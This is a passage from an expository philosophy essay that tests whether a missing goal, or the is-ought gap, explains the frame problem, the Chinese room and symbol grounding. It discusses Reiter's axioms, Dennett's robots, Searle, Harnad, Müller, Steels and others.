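The program also has the facts that the milk is poisoned and that the aunt is alive at the start, but it still can't deduce that she dies. The rule about drinking applies only if she is alive when she drinks, and the program has no statement that she survived the pouring of the milk. It needs another rule, that people survive the mixing of substances. Rules that specify what an action leaves unchanged are called frame axioms.

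The number of frame axioms grows quickly. Suppose a household robot has 10 actions and 20 properties can change, with each action changing 2 of them. Each action leaves the other 18 alone, so the programmers have to write 10 × 18 = 180 frame axioms, compared with only 20 statements about what the actions change. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give a higher estimate of about twice the number of actions times the number of properties. A true-or-false property needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false, which would bring the robot's total to 360.

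The obvious shortcut is to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. STRIPS does this, but the default is hard to state in logic. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. A program that assumes as few changes as possible should conclude that the victim dies. But the default gives it no reason to prefer this outcome to one in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives, because both involve equally few changes.

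### Reiter's axiom

In 1991 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter combined several earlier ideas into a solution that needs no defaults. Instead of listing what each action does, the programmer lists, for each property, everything that could change it. The result is a *successor state axiom*, which looks like this in a slightly simplified form:

```
F(Do(a, s))  ≡  γ⁺(a, s)  ∨  [ F(s)  ∧  ¬γ⁻(a, s) ]
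```

F is a property that can change, such as the aunt's being alive, and F(s) means that it holds in situation s. Do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in s. The symbol ≡ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". γ⁺ stands for a complete description of the circumstances in which a would make F true, and γ⁻ for a complete description of those in which a would make F false. The axiom means that F holds after the action if and only if either the action makes it true, or it already held and the action does not make it false.

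Nothing in the mystery brings anyone to life, so γ⁺ is never satisfied for "alive". There is one entry under γ⁻, which is drinking something poisonous. The axiom becomes:

```
x is alive after a   ≡   x is alive before a,
                         and a is not x drinking something poisoned
```

Pouring milk is a different action from drinking, so the aunt is alive after the pouring if and only if she was alive before it. She is therefore alive when she drinks, and the program can deduce her death.

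The solution depends on the words "if and only if". An ordinary rule that drinking poison kills people doesn't rule out other causes of death. Reiter's axiom lists every action that can change a property, so any other action leaves the property as it was. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) explains that, with this solution, a complete description of a robot's capabilities needs one successor state axiom for each property. The household robot needs 20 of them and no frame axioms. These axioms are short because the robot's actions have only 20 effects in total, an average of one action per axiom.

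*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* points out that the solution assumes the programmer has listed every cause of change and that there are no standing constraints between properties, such as the rule that two blocks can't each be on top of the other. Thielscher adds that the program may still have to carry each fact forward one situation at a time. Researchers have since found ways to deal with indirect effects, simultaneous actions and uncertain outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

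This part of the frame problem therefore does not result from the is-ought gap. A program with excellent values would still have been unable to deduce that the aunt survived the milk, and Reiter made the deduction possible by adding information about causes. But his axiom works only after somebody has decided which causes to list. That is easy for a tea party in a story and harder for a robot in a real kitchen, which could encounter thousands of things that might matter.

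### Dennett's robots

That difficulty is what philosophers usually mean by the frame problem. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes it as the puzzle of how a purely mechanistic system can keep responding to what matters as the context changes.

Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces the problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this information but had not worked out that the bomb would come along with the battery.

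The designers build a new robot, R1D1, that deduces the side-effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their last model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant to "the project at hand". It is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to the list of those it must ignore, when its bomb also explodes.

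Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, another of the founders of AI, to explain R2D1's trouble. In ordinary logic, a new axiom can add conclusions but never remove any. So a program with axioms about relevance will still produce all the useless theorems, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy".

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that designers could not safely give the robot a short list of things to check, because any fact the robot has stored could turn out to matter. Today's date is usually irrelevant to watering a fern, but it matters if the water company is repairing the pipes today. Fodor called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast retrieval doesn't solve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a search engine needs only a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone first has to realise that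 those are the things to look up.

Hubert Dreyfus had a related objection to storing common sense as statements. A programmer could try to record which facts matter in which context. But a raised hand is a bid at an auction and a request to speak in a classroom, so the program would first have to recognise which setting it is in. To do that, it would need to know which features of a room matter, perhaps the rows of chairs or the person at the front. Dreyfus thought this would depend on a wider context, which the program would have to recognise in turn. He called the result "a regress of contexts". In 1984 Douglas Lenat, who had written AM, began Cyc, the largest attempt to do what Dreyfus thought hopeless. Its staff wrote down common sense in millions of explicit statements. If Dreyfus and Fodor are right, a bigger store does not help by itself, because each new statement is also one more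 thing that might be relevant.

The regress would stop if a program could recognise some contexts without consulting a statement about which features matter, as a smoke alarm responds to smoke. Dreyfus answered that people cope with an open-ended variety of situations, and he doubted that any fixed set of features would be enough. This is a serious objection to a particular design, but it is a prediction about what such programs will be able to do and does not follow from Hume's law.

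### If the robot already has a goal

Relevance does depend on purposes, and Froese is right that facts alone do not determine it. Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. If its job is to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. If its job is to clean the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now exposed. Both facts follow from the same action, and a list of the facts would not show which matters more.

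But once there is a purpose, relevance to it seems to be a factual question. We could say that a fact is relevant to a decision if taking it into account would change which action best serves the purpose. By this definition, the bomb's position is relevant to R1 and the colour of the walls is not, and neither answer requires a value judgement beyond the choice of purpose.

We can test Froese's diagnosis by supplying a goal and seeing whether the difficulty goes away. In Dennett's story, all three robots already have the goal of saving the battery, and all three fail, even R2D1, which sorts its conclusions by their relevance to that goal.

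Giving the robot better facts doesn't help either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 has the exact probability of every effect of its actions, such as 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. R1D1 still has to find the statement about the bomb among all the others before time runs out. The definition of relevance doesn't help it do this, because applying the definition means checking whether each fact would change the best action, and the robot doesn't have time. It would also have to check combinations of facts, because the bomb's being on the wagon matters only together with the fact that things on a wagon move with it. A robot with a thousand facts has 499,500 pairs to consider.

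If we take away the robot's goal instead, the difficulty disappears. Nothing is relevant to a purpose the robot doesn't have, so it has nothing to search for and can simply do nothing, like the monkey's planner without a goal. The broad frame problem therefore arises for systems that have goals. A missing goal would explain why nothing is relevant to a program, but not why a program with a goal can't find what is relevant in time. Chess programs had a milder version of this problem for decades. They had a clear goal and all the rules, but there were far too many lines of play to examine.

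Froese's defenders can reply that the goal has to be the robot's own. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), which Froese co-wrote, holds that living agents, as the source of their own goals, "escape the problem" of working out what is relevant from everything they know, because relevance is already part of what they perceive. Dennett's R1 is an awkward case for this view because its only task is to fend for itself and the battery is its energy supply, which gives it something very like a need. One can object that the designers gave it that need. But even a need that was fully R1's own would explain only why the bomb matters to R1, not how R1 could notice that the bomb was coming along with the battery. Even birds, which have needs of their own if anything does, can fail to notice a danger such as a window.

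The frame problem also involves oughts, but they are instrumental. Fodor asks which beliefs the robot "ought to re-evaluate" after it acts, and a similar question is when it ought to stop thinking. How long it should deliberate depends on its goal, how bad a mistake would be and how much time is left before the bomb goes off. Working that out also takes time, so at some point the robot has to follow a stopping procedure without first deliberating about whether to follow it. An engineer can supply that procedure, much as engineers supplied the goals and ratings of earlier programs.

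### Search heuristics

Most symbolic programs use heuristics to decide what is relevant, and these usually find what matters but sometimes miss it. McDermott called one of them the "sleeping dog" strategy. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, and leaves everything else as it was. It doesn't infer that the temperature of the room is unchanged, because it never considers the temperature.

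This avoids Minsky's objection, because the strategy is part of how the program runs rather than an axiom it reasons from. It also weakens the regress argument that Froese took from Dreyfus, in which every statement about relevance needs another statement to make *it* relevant. A program can favor certain facts without storing a statement that says to favor them. McCarthy had already designed the Advice Taker this way. Its "want" statement led it directly to the file on travel, so it did not need to establish that its other files were irrelevant.

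Minsky and Roger Schank proposed the more ambitious method of storing stereotyped situations. A program with a stereotype of a restaurant would look for a table and a menu, assume there was a kitchen, and check for departures from the usual pattern.

Defenders of heuristics can add that people are not very good at judging what is relevant either. In Dennett's example, people moving a piano think the whole operation through and then get stuck on an obstacle they could easily have foreseen. He suspects that we avoid disaster less by planning well than by remembering stories about other people's mistakes and checking our progress as we go. If that is how human intelligence works, it is unfair to demand that a robot never overlook anything.

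Fodor accepted that people have limits but did not think this answered his question, which was where to draw the boundary around the information a program will consider. A heuristic draws that boundary, but it can leave out something relevant. The sleeping dog strategy, for example, assumes that an action changes only what the program's rules say it changes. If a robot takes a teacup out of the cupboard with a spoon in it, the spoon moves too, but the robot will later look for the spoon in the cupboard. Dennett has similar doubts about stereotypes. They work in ordinary situations, but when something unexpected happens the program can't recover gracefully, and a designer has to add a provision for that case. He compares the resulting behaviour to that of insects, whose fixed routines can go absurdly wrong in unusual conditions. Critics also point out that symbolic AI had its successes in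 games and other small domains, where the programmers knew in advance what could be relevant.

Fodor is right that a heuristic doesn't explain what makes its boundary a good one. But an engineer doesn't need a general theory of relevance to build something that works. She can try different boundaries and keep the ones that lead to fewer disasters, and natural selection presumably did something similar for us. How far this will take a symbolic program is an empirical question. The record of hand-written rules gives reason for doubt, but it doesn't establish the failure "in principle" that Froese claims. Dennett thinks the frame problem is "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI", since people must have some way of ignoring most of what they know, and nobody had explained how they do it. Lormand (1998) is more dismissive in *Frame Problem*, and considers the philosophers' objections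 "merely superficially related" to the problem McCarthy and Hayes described.

### Categories that already reflect goals

Another of Fodor's examples raises doubts about Froese's argument from the opposite side. He defines a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. The assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged now looks false, even though he has only switched off a fridge. To save the assumption, we have to exclude "fridgeon" and keep words like "red" and "alive". A list of facts doesn't give us a reason to do this, because the facts about fridgeons are also true.

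Every symbolic program depends on a choice of this kind, and people usually make it with a purpose in mind. The household robot has the predicate "Dry" because somebody wanted to keep plants alive. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, a survey of logics of action, that the right model of an action can depend on the modeller's knowledge and goals. Most of us would model "turn the computer off" as an action that sometimes fails for no apparent reason, while an expert can model it as one whose result depends on identifiable conditions. If goals shape the categories from the start, perhaps a program's representations are never purely factual and the argument's first premise is false.

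Hilary Putnam gave the best-known philosophical defence of the idea that facts and values are entangled, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). One of his examples is the word "cruel". A historian who calls a king cruel both describes and condemns him. Hare and others tried to split such words into a neutral description, such as "causing deep suffering", and a separate disapproval. Putnam replied that the description doesn't pick out the right cases. Surgeons caused terrible pain before there were anaesthetics, but they were not usually being cruel, and ruining someone's talent can be very cruel even if it causes no obvious pain. To apply the word correctly, one has to understand the evaluation. Putnam also argued that scientists, including physicists, rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they decide which theories to accept.

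Suppose a gardening robot stores Weed(dandelion) in its memory. If "weed" means a plant that the owner doesn't want, this is a fact about the owner. If it means a plant that ought not to be there, then the robot's representations are not all factual, and the robot can deduce an ought from them without breaking Hume's law. Programmers can easily add a norm to a program this way without noticing.

Putnam's examples concern particular words. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) make a more general claim about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The designer normally supplies both the reward and a *state representation*, which determines what differences between situations the program can register. Amir and colleagues think that a living agent's goals shape which differences it registers,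 contrary to the usual assumption that the state representation describes the world and the reward then evaluates it. A person who wants to cross a busy road needs to register the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road needs to register which cars are taxis and whether they are free. Amir and colleagues credit the idea to the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group different objects together as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking.

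In their theory, a goal is a ranking of possible experiences (strictly, of probability distributions over sequences of observations and actions). Writing A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", they define when two experiences count as the same:

```
A ~ B   if and only if   A ≽ B  and  B ≽ A
```

Experiences that serve a goal equally well form a single *telic state*, from the Greek *telos*, meaning "goal". Suppose there are six routes to the park. For someone who only wants to get there, all six belong to one state. If she also wants a coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form one state and the rest form another.

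This reverses the order in Froese's argument, because the goal comes before the description. It doesn't follow that a program could recover the goal from the description, since the categories show which differences matter to an agent but not which side of a difference it prefers. Suppose another walker owes the café's owner money and wants to avoid him. His ranking of the routes is the opposite of hers, but he sorts them into the same two groups, because exchanging A and B in the definition changes nothing.

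A goal doesn't always determine the categories either. Amir and colleagues recognise that a real agent can't distinguish between very similar chances of success, so they let it ignore differences below some threshold. If the threshold is five percentage points, a route with an 80% chance of coffee counts as equivalent to one with 84%, and the 84% route counts as equivalent to one with 88%, but the 80% and 88% routes are not equivalent. The routes therefore don't fall into separate groups, and the agent needs another rule to divide them.

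Amir and colleagues also apply the theory to choosing goals. They suggest that an agent could choose a goal by checking whether it can reach the resulting states with limited effort. In the opening of a chess game, for example, "develop your pieces" is a more usable goal than "checkmate the king". Their algorithm can produce a new goal in this way, but it takes the agent's current goal as an input, so it only adds intermediate steps toward an end the agent already has.

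Hume's law applies to factual statements even when someone's purposes influenced the choice of categories. "Route 3 passes the café" is true or false whether or not anybody wants coffee. The goal explains why an agent stores the statement, just as an interest in cycling explains why some maps show steep hills, but nothing on such a map implies that anyone ought to cycle. The proof about the drowning child applies unchanged to statements like the one about Route 3. So the first premise holds for programs whose statements merely reflect somebody's purposes, but not for programs that use words like "weed" in the normative sense. The premise would be false on a stricter definition, under which a representation is factual only if no one's purposes influenced the choice of categories, because hardly any program has such representations.

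In practice the goals came first, and the programmers chose facts to suit them. This is a bigger problem for the picture behind Froese's premise, in which a program starts with neutral facts and then has to find a goal, than for the premise itself. Froese could accept all of this and answer that the purposes in the robot's vocabulary belong to the people who wrote it. His argument would then depend again on the requirement that a system's norms be its own.

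## The Chinese room, symbol grounding and standards of correct meaning

The Chinese room and the symbol grounding problem concern the other half of Froese's claim, about what "ought to be meant". Both are about whether a program's symbols can mean anything to the program itself.

### Searle's argument

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. Suppose a man in a story orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but such a program could use stored information about restaurants to answer that he didn't. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle tested this claim by imagining himself doing the program's work.

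He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to pass out in response to which others, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he passes out answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. His argument is roughly this:

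1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program and does not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also gives a more general version of the argument, from 1984. Programs are purely formal, minds have contents (their thoughts are about things), and formal operations alone are not enough for content, so programs alone are not enough for minds. Neither version implies that machines can't think, since Searle regards brains as machines that think. He denies only that anything could think *solely* because it runs the right program.

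According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

That answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person doesn't. McCarthy (1980) rejected this assumption in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, arguing that the process running in the man's head might understand Chinese even though the man does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher David Cole supported a similar view by imagining personal questions. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?", the answer will not be Searle's height, so it seems odd to treat Searle as the one whose understanding matters.

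These objections weaken the first premise, because something other than the person running the program might understand Chinese. They don't show that anything in the room understands it. Searle thinks the supposed Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might count as understanding something too, since we can describe digestion as information processing.

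The *robot reply* puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that the man in the room could do this computer's job too. Some of the characters he receives would come from the camera, and some of those he passes out would move the robot's legs, but he would know neither. Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a connection running through a man who doesn't understand the symbols is the wrong kind, and that some other connection between symbols and the world might still be the right one.

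None of Searle's premises contains an ought, so we can try the test that worked for the frame problem, which is to add a goal. Suppose the people outside pay the man for every answer they judge correct. He now wants to answer correctly, and he can fail by misreading a rule, but he still doesn't know which character means "hamburger".

Froese's defenders could object that this is the wrong goal, because the man cares about money and the story is about food. If he were hungry, and certain Chinese characters reliably brought him a hamburger, he would soon learn something about what they meant. That seems right, but his hunger helps only because he can see and taste what arrives. He needs a connection between the characters and hamburgers as well as a reason to care about it.

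### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad made that connection the centre of the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he asks how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system instead of "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads to more characters, never to what they mean. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage to learn Chinese this way, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts with little more to go on. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a *first* language, and he compares a purely symbolic program to that learner.

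His solution is to build symbols up from the senses in three stages. The first consists of *iconic representations*, which are copies of the patterns that objects produce on the sense organs, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. They let a system judge how alike two things look, but not what either of them is. *Categorical representations* keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from donkeys, mules and everything else, and the system attaches the name "horse" to them. It can then combine names into descriptions:

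```
zebra = horse & stripes
```

Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could use the description "a horse with stripes" to identify a zebra on first seeing one. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the two simpler words.

Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn the categories. It would receive icons with "feedback indicating their names" and adjust its connections until it sorted them correctly. The result is a hybrid of symbolic AI and neural networks. Harnad argues that it differs from a symbolic program with a camera attached, because how the system handles "horse" depends on what horses look like as well as on the arbitrary shape of the symbol.

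*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Searle's criticism applies to both neural networks and symbolic AI, while Harnad's applies only to symbolic AI, and that Harnad is hopeful about solving the problem he raises. Harnad admits that a system could pass all his tests without having subjective meaning, but he doubts that any test could do better.

### How a symbol can be wrong

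Feedback requires a standard for telling right answers from wrong ones. In Harnad's scheme, that standard presumably comes from a teacher who already knows what "horse" means.

Without a teacher, the network's mistakes are hard to identify. Suppose it produces "horse" when shown a horse, but also when shown a cow on a dark night. We could conclude either that "horse" means horse and the network makes mistakes at night, or that "horse" means "horse, or cow on a dark night" and the network is always right. A complete list of which inputs cause which outputs fits both conclusions. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it is why many of them think that a symbol means something only if there is a standard by which someone can use it wrongly.

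This supports the premise about meaning that Froese's argument needs but that he doesn't state in his slides. It is less clear that the standard involves an *ought*. Once we know that "Dry" means dry, whether Dry(fern) is correct is a matter of fact that depends only on the soil. Philosophers including Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss have argued that nothing follows from this about what a speaker ought to do. A liar who calls wet soil dry says something false, but she uses the word with its usual meaning and may have a good reason to lie. If these philosophers are right, Hume's law doesn't prevent facts from determining what a symbol means.

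Froese could reply that there are many ways of sorting uses into correct and incorrect, and that something has to make one of them the standard for this system. Harnad takes an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people first apply the word "gold" to a shiny yellow metal and later discover fool's gold, which looks the same. They would have to look for new features, but Harnad writes that "gold" would still be the right word for what they "had been trying to pick out all along". The standard in this case comes from what people were trying to do, and a feature detector isn't trying to do anything unless it has a goal.

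### Müller on meaning without goals

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions to the grounding problem and rejected all of them for assuming meaning that they were meant to explain. They set an especially strict test for any solution, which they call the zero semantic commitment condition. The system may not start with innate meanings, and nobody who already understands meanings may supply them from outside, as Harnad's teacher appears to do. The system may, however, use its own capacities and resources.

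Taddeo and Floridi later proposed a solution that they thought passed this test. It starts with a simple robot whose sensor and motors are linked so that it follows a wall. When the robot acts, it enters an internal state corresponding to the action, and this state serves as the first, primitive meaning of a symbol. The purpose of the action plays no direct part in generating the meaning, so nobody has to give the robot a goal.

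In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) presents Taddeo and Floridi with a dilemma. If their wall-following robot is trying to do something, it has a goal, which was either built in or supplied from outside. They had rejected rival robots for this reason, because the robots' design marked certain results as successes. If the wall-following robot isn't trying to do anything, it is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, and by their own account a sunflower's movements have no meaning. Müller argues that "without goals, there is no 'trying', nothing is 'better', and there is no 'success'".

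His analysis is the closest parallel to Froese's argument in the literature on grounding. He describes the crucial step as a move from descriptive to prescriptive language, much as Hume did. He considers goals necessary for meaning but, unlike Froese's slides, adds that they are not sufficient, since plants and single-celled organisms have goals without having symbols that mean anything.

Müller's dilemma seems right about the wall-following robot, but it also shows that the test is too strict. Animals are born with goals such as finding food, and Müller thinks a species might develop symbols for the things its members care about. The ban on innate resources appears to exclude this explanation. If no living thing could pass the test, a robot's failure doesn't show that it lacks something we have. Froese's requirement that norms be the system's own has the same problem if it rules out every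 outside source.

Müller adds that even purely formal operations seem to need norms. A logical system has rules that determine which strings are well formed and which steps are allowed, so a machine that runs it can make mistakes. This is a problem for Froese, who grants that his laptop processes inputs and calculates outputs. If norms that come only from users can't give the laptop's symbols meaning, it isn't obvious how they can make what it does a calculation. Searle is more consistent. He holds that computers don't even manipulate symbols, because the symbols don't symbolise anything.

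Müller's earlier paper, *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (2009), makes a more sweeping argument about the theory that the mind is a digital computer. If the mind computes with meaningful symbols, the theory presupposes meaning. If it computes with meaningless ones, he argues, nothing in it could ground them, because grounding requires processes that are already about something. This second claim is open to doubt. A network can adjust its connections after each error without understanding what it is doing, just as natural selection produced eyes without understanding them.

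### Steels's language games

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), the AI researcher Luc Steels argues that engineers had already got further than philosophers on symbol grounding. His evidence comes from experiments in which robots and simulated agents develop their own vocabulary. His main example is a guessing game about colours.

In each round, two agents, a speaker and a hearer, look at the same set of coloured samples. The speaker chooses a sample and looks for a colour category that distinguishes it from the others, creating a new category if necessary. It then produces a word for that category, or invents one if it has none. The hearer guesses which sample the speaker chose. If the guess is right, both agents strengthen the link between the word and the category. If it is wrong, the speaker indicates the right sample and both adjust their links.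 Over many rounds with changing partners, the agents come to share a set of colour words and guess more accurately. Steels treats this increase in success as the objective test of whether he has solved the grounding problem.

Müller asks for whom the agents' communication is a success. He answers that Steels defined success from outside, and that the programmers chose the settings that achieve it. A hypothetical change to the program supports his answer. If the agents strengthened their links after *wrong* guesses, they would favour words that misled their partners, and nothing in the samples or the agents' bodies would count against this. The rule that rewards right guesses plays the same role as the ratings in Lenat's AM.

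But this criticism applies more to the goal of communicating, which Steels supplied, than to the meanings of the words, which he left to the agents. If the population settles on "wabo" for reds, a hearer that responds to "wabo" by choosing a green sample has made a mistake by a standard that arose from the agents' own history. The goal may be built into people too, since children seem to want to communicate before anyone could have given them a reason to.

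Müller also remarks that a model of lactation doesn't produce milk, so a model of communication needn't produce meaning. Steels's defenders could answer that a model of addition does produce sums. Which comparison is better depends on whether meaning comes only from what a system does, or also from what it is made of or what it experiences.

Müller distinguishes two problems. The "easy" one is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables a system to do. The "hard" one is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, including the experience of understanding. He recommends working on the easy one. Steels has made progress on it, though Abbate and Gaudenzi note in *Grounding Intelligence* that Steels's games involve little more than naming things and following formal instructions.

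### Norms of use and values

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that the grounding problem doesn't apply to language models, although they learn mostly from text and so resemble Harnad's dictionary learner on an enormous scale. He starts from a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which two people on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins to impersonate one of them. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick.

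Gubelmann imagines that the octopus has also listened to two other islanders, who talk only about fending off bears. The octopus could then give excellent advice on fending off a bear without ever having encountered a stick. He concludes that anyone who still thinks something is missing must be relying on a theory in which words get their meanings by being matched to things. He prefers the theory that a community's norms of use give words their meanings. These norms leave patterns in what people write, and a model can infer the norms from these patterns.

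Gubelmann thus agrees that meaning requires norms, but he locates them in the community of speakers. His account explains why the word "dog" in a model's output means dog, just as "Monday" on a printed timetable means Monday. This account doesn't show that the word means anything to the model, and Gubelmann leaves open whether language models can understand meaning. A model might represent English speakers' norms as facts about English speakers, like the outsider in Mackie's reply to Searle who reports the rules of promising without accepting them.

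Mollo and Millière argue that the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model uses internally also need grounding. Gubelmann replies that there is no reason to treat these vectors as symbols in an inner language, partly because language models were poor at systematic reasoning, such as recognising valid inferences. Models have since become far better at formal reasoning. This removes one of his reasons for thinking that they don't use inner symbols, but it doesn't prove that they do.

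Abbate and Gaudenzi think there is a more basic difficulty, which they call the Value Grounding Problem: how can an agent have values of its own, without third parties having transferred them to it? Sugar is valuable to an animal because of what it does for the animal's body, whether or not the animal has a symbol for sugar. On their view, a system must have values of its own before it can have a rich language of its own.

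Abbate and Gaudenzi deny that a machine solves this problem by learning from rewards. The machine may work out for itself which objects are valuable, but in their view values belong to an agent only if they arise from its own bodily experience. A cockroach is born ready to flee from toads, a fear it inherited from its ancestors. They still count the fear as the cockroach's own, because it acts on the fear through its own body and can modify what it inherited.

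This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the test. If values that came from outside can become the cockroach's own, a robot's values can also become its own even though they came from outside. The test is now what the robot does with its values, and perhaps what it experiences. Abbate and Gaudenzi partly accept this, since they think robots that regulate their own internal states are a promising direction for research.

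### Liu's proofs

A proof that symbolic systems can't ground their own symbols would strengthen Froese's "in principle" claim. Liu (2025), in *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, offers four. Each symbol has a set of symbols that define it, and a set G contains the symbols that experience grounds directly. If C(s) contains s together with every symbol that helps to define it, directly or indirectly, Liu's definition is:

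```
s is groundable   if and only if   C(s) and G share at least one symbol
```

This is already weaker than what Harnad meant. If someone defines "zorp" as "a horse that blicks" and "blicks" means nothing, "zorp" still counts as groundable because "horse" is groundable.

Liu's first theorem is about a system in which G is empty. By definition, nothing in it is groundable, which restates Harnad's point about the dictionary. Liu then claims that such a system can't consistently and completely determine which of its sentences are groundable. The proof uses a sentence P that in effect asserts "P is not groundable", a technique borrowed from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. But P is true in this system, and the system can prove it and correctly answer "not groundable" for every other sentence. Liu objects that a consistent system "should not" prove sentences that are meaningless by its own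 definitions, but violating that demand doesn't make a system inconsistent.

The second theorem allows G to contain a finite number of symbols. Liu argues that the new self-referring sentence can't be groundable, because the system would then prove its negation. But a sentence can be groundable and false, like "The fern is a horse." If one of the symbols in the self-referring sentence is in G, the sentence is groundable and therefore false, and the system can consistently prove its negation. Liu's argument requires every groundable sentence to be true, which the definition doesn't imply.

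The third theorem concerns rules for grounding new sentences. Liu rightly points out that deduction can't introduce a symbol for an experience the system has never had, though in practice a sensor can. In the other part of the theorem, a rule grounds P once the system has proved "P is not groundable", which makes that sentence false. This is a change rather than the contradiction Liu claims, just as a robot can prove that nobody has watered the fern and then water it.

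The last theorem, that no fixed algorithm could manage the grounding process, applies the second theorem to a larger system, so it fails for the same reason. Liu also assumes in an appendix that if a program can always check whether one symbol directly helps to define another, it can always check whether a chain of definitions connects them. This isn't always true for an infinite set of symbols. Harnad had warned in 1990 that people "zealously misapplied" Gödel's results to the mind, and that the results were largely irrelevant to it.

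### Do the three problems share a root?

Like Froese, Harnad connects these problems, calling the frame problem a misdiagnosed symptom of the grounding problem. His example is a program that seems to understand a scene until it fails to account for a phone still existing after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He thinks such blunders will continue as long as the program's symbols are ungrounded. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also links the two problems, tracing both to a misunderstanding in AI about what a symbol is.

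Harnad's diagnosis doesn't fit the technical frame problem. Reiter's axioms let a program deduce that the phone is still there even though its symbols are ungrounded. A robot with grounded symbols would still need that deduction after leaving the room, because it could no longer see the phone. His diagnosis is more plausible for the broader problem of unforeseen circumstances. A system that learns from the world can notice things its programmers never described, although it then has more to sort through.

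The same issue came up when Froese and the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi submitted *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* (2019) to a journal. A referee objected that they had merged different problems into one. The referee said the frame problem was more specific than the other two, and that its formal version was fairly well solved. Froese and Taguchi replied that they hadn't meant the formal version. They changed the text to refer to "generalizations" of the frame problem, and described the three as specific problems through which people had discussed one overarching problem of meaning.

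The reply deals with the technical frame problem, but it gives no reason to think that the remaining problems have a single source. Another of Froese and Taguchi's answers to the referee suggests why these problems seem to have one. They preferred not to restrict "meaning" to the content of symbols, because it could also refer to relevance. But either can exist without the other. Water matters to a plant, which has no symbols, and a person can understand a sentence about the width of a stranger's bookshelf without caring about it.

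If a missing goal were the common root, supplying one should help with all of the problems:

| Problem | What is missing | Would adding a goal supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical frame problem | A concise way to state what an action leaves unchanged | No. Reiter's axioms do this without a goal. |
| Broad frame problem | A way to find what is relevant in time | No. A goal determines what is relevant but doesn't find it. |
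| Symbol grounding | A connection between symbols and things, with a standard for correct use | In part. A goal might supply the standard, but not the connection. |
| Chinese room | Understanding | No. The man can want to answer correctly and still not understand. |
| Value Grounding Problem | Values that are the agent's own | Only if the added goal becomes the agent's own. |

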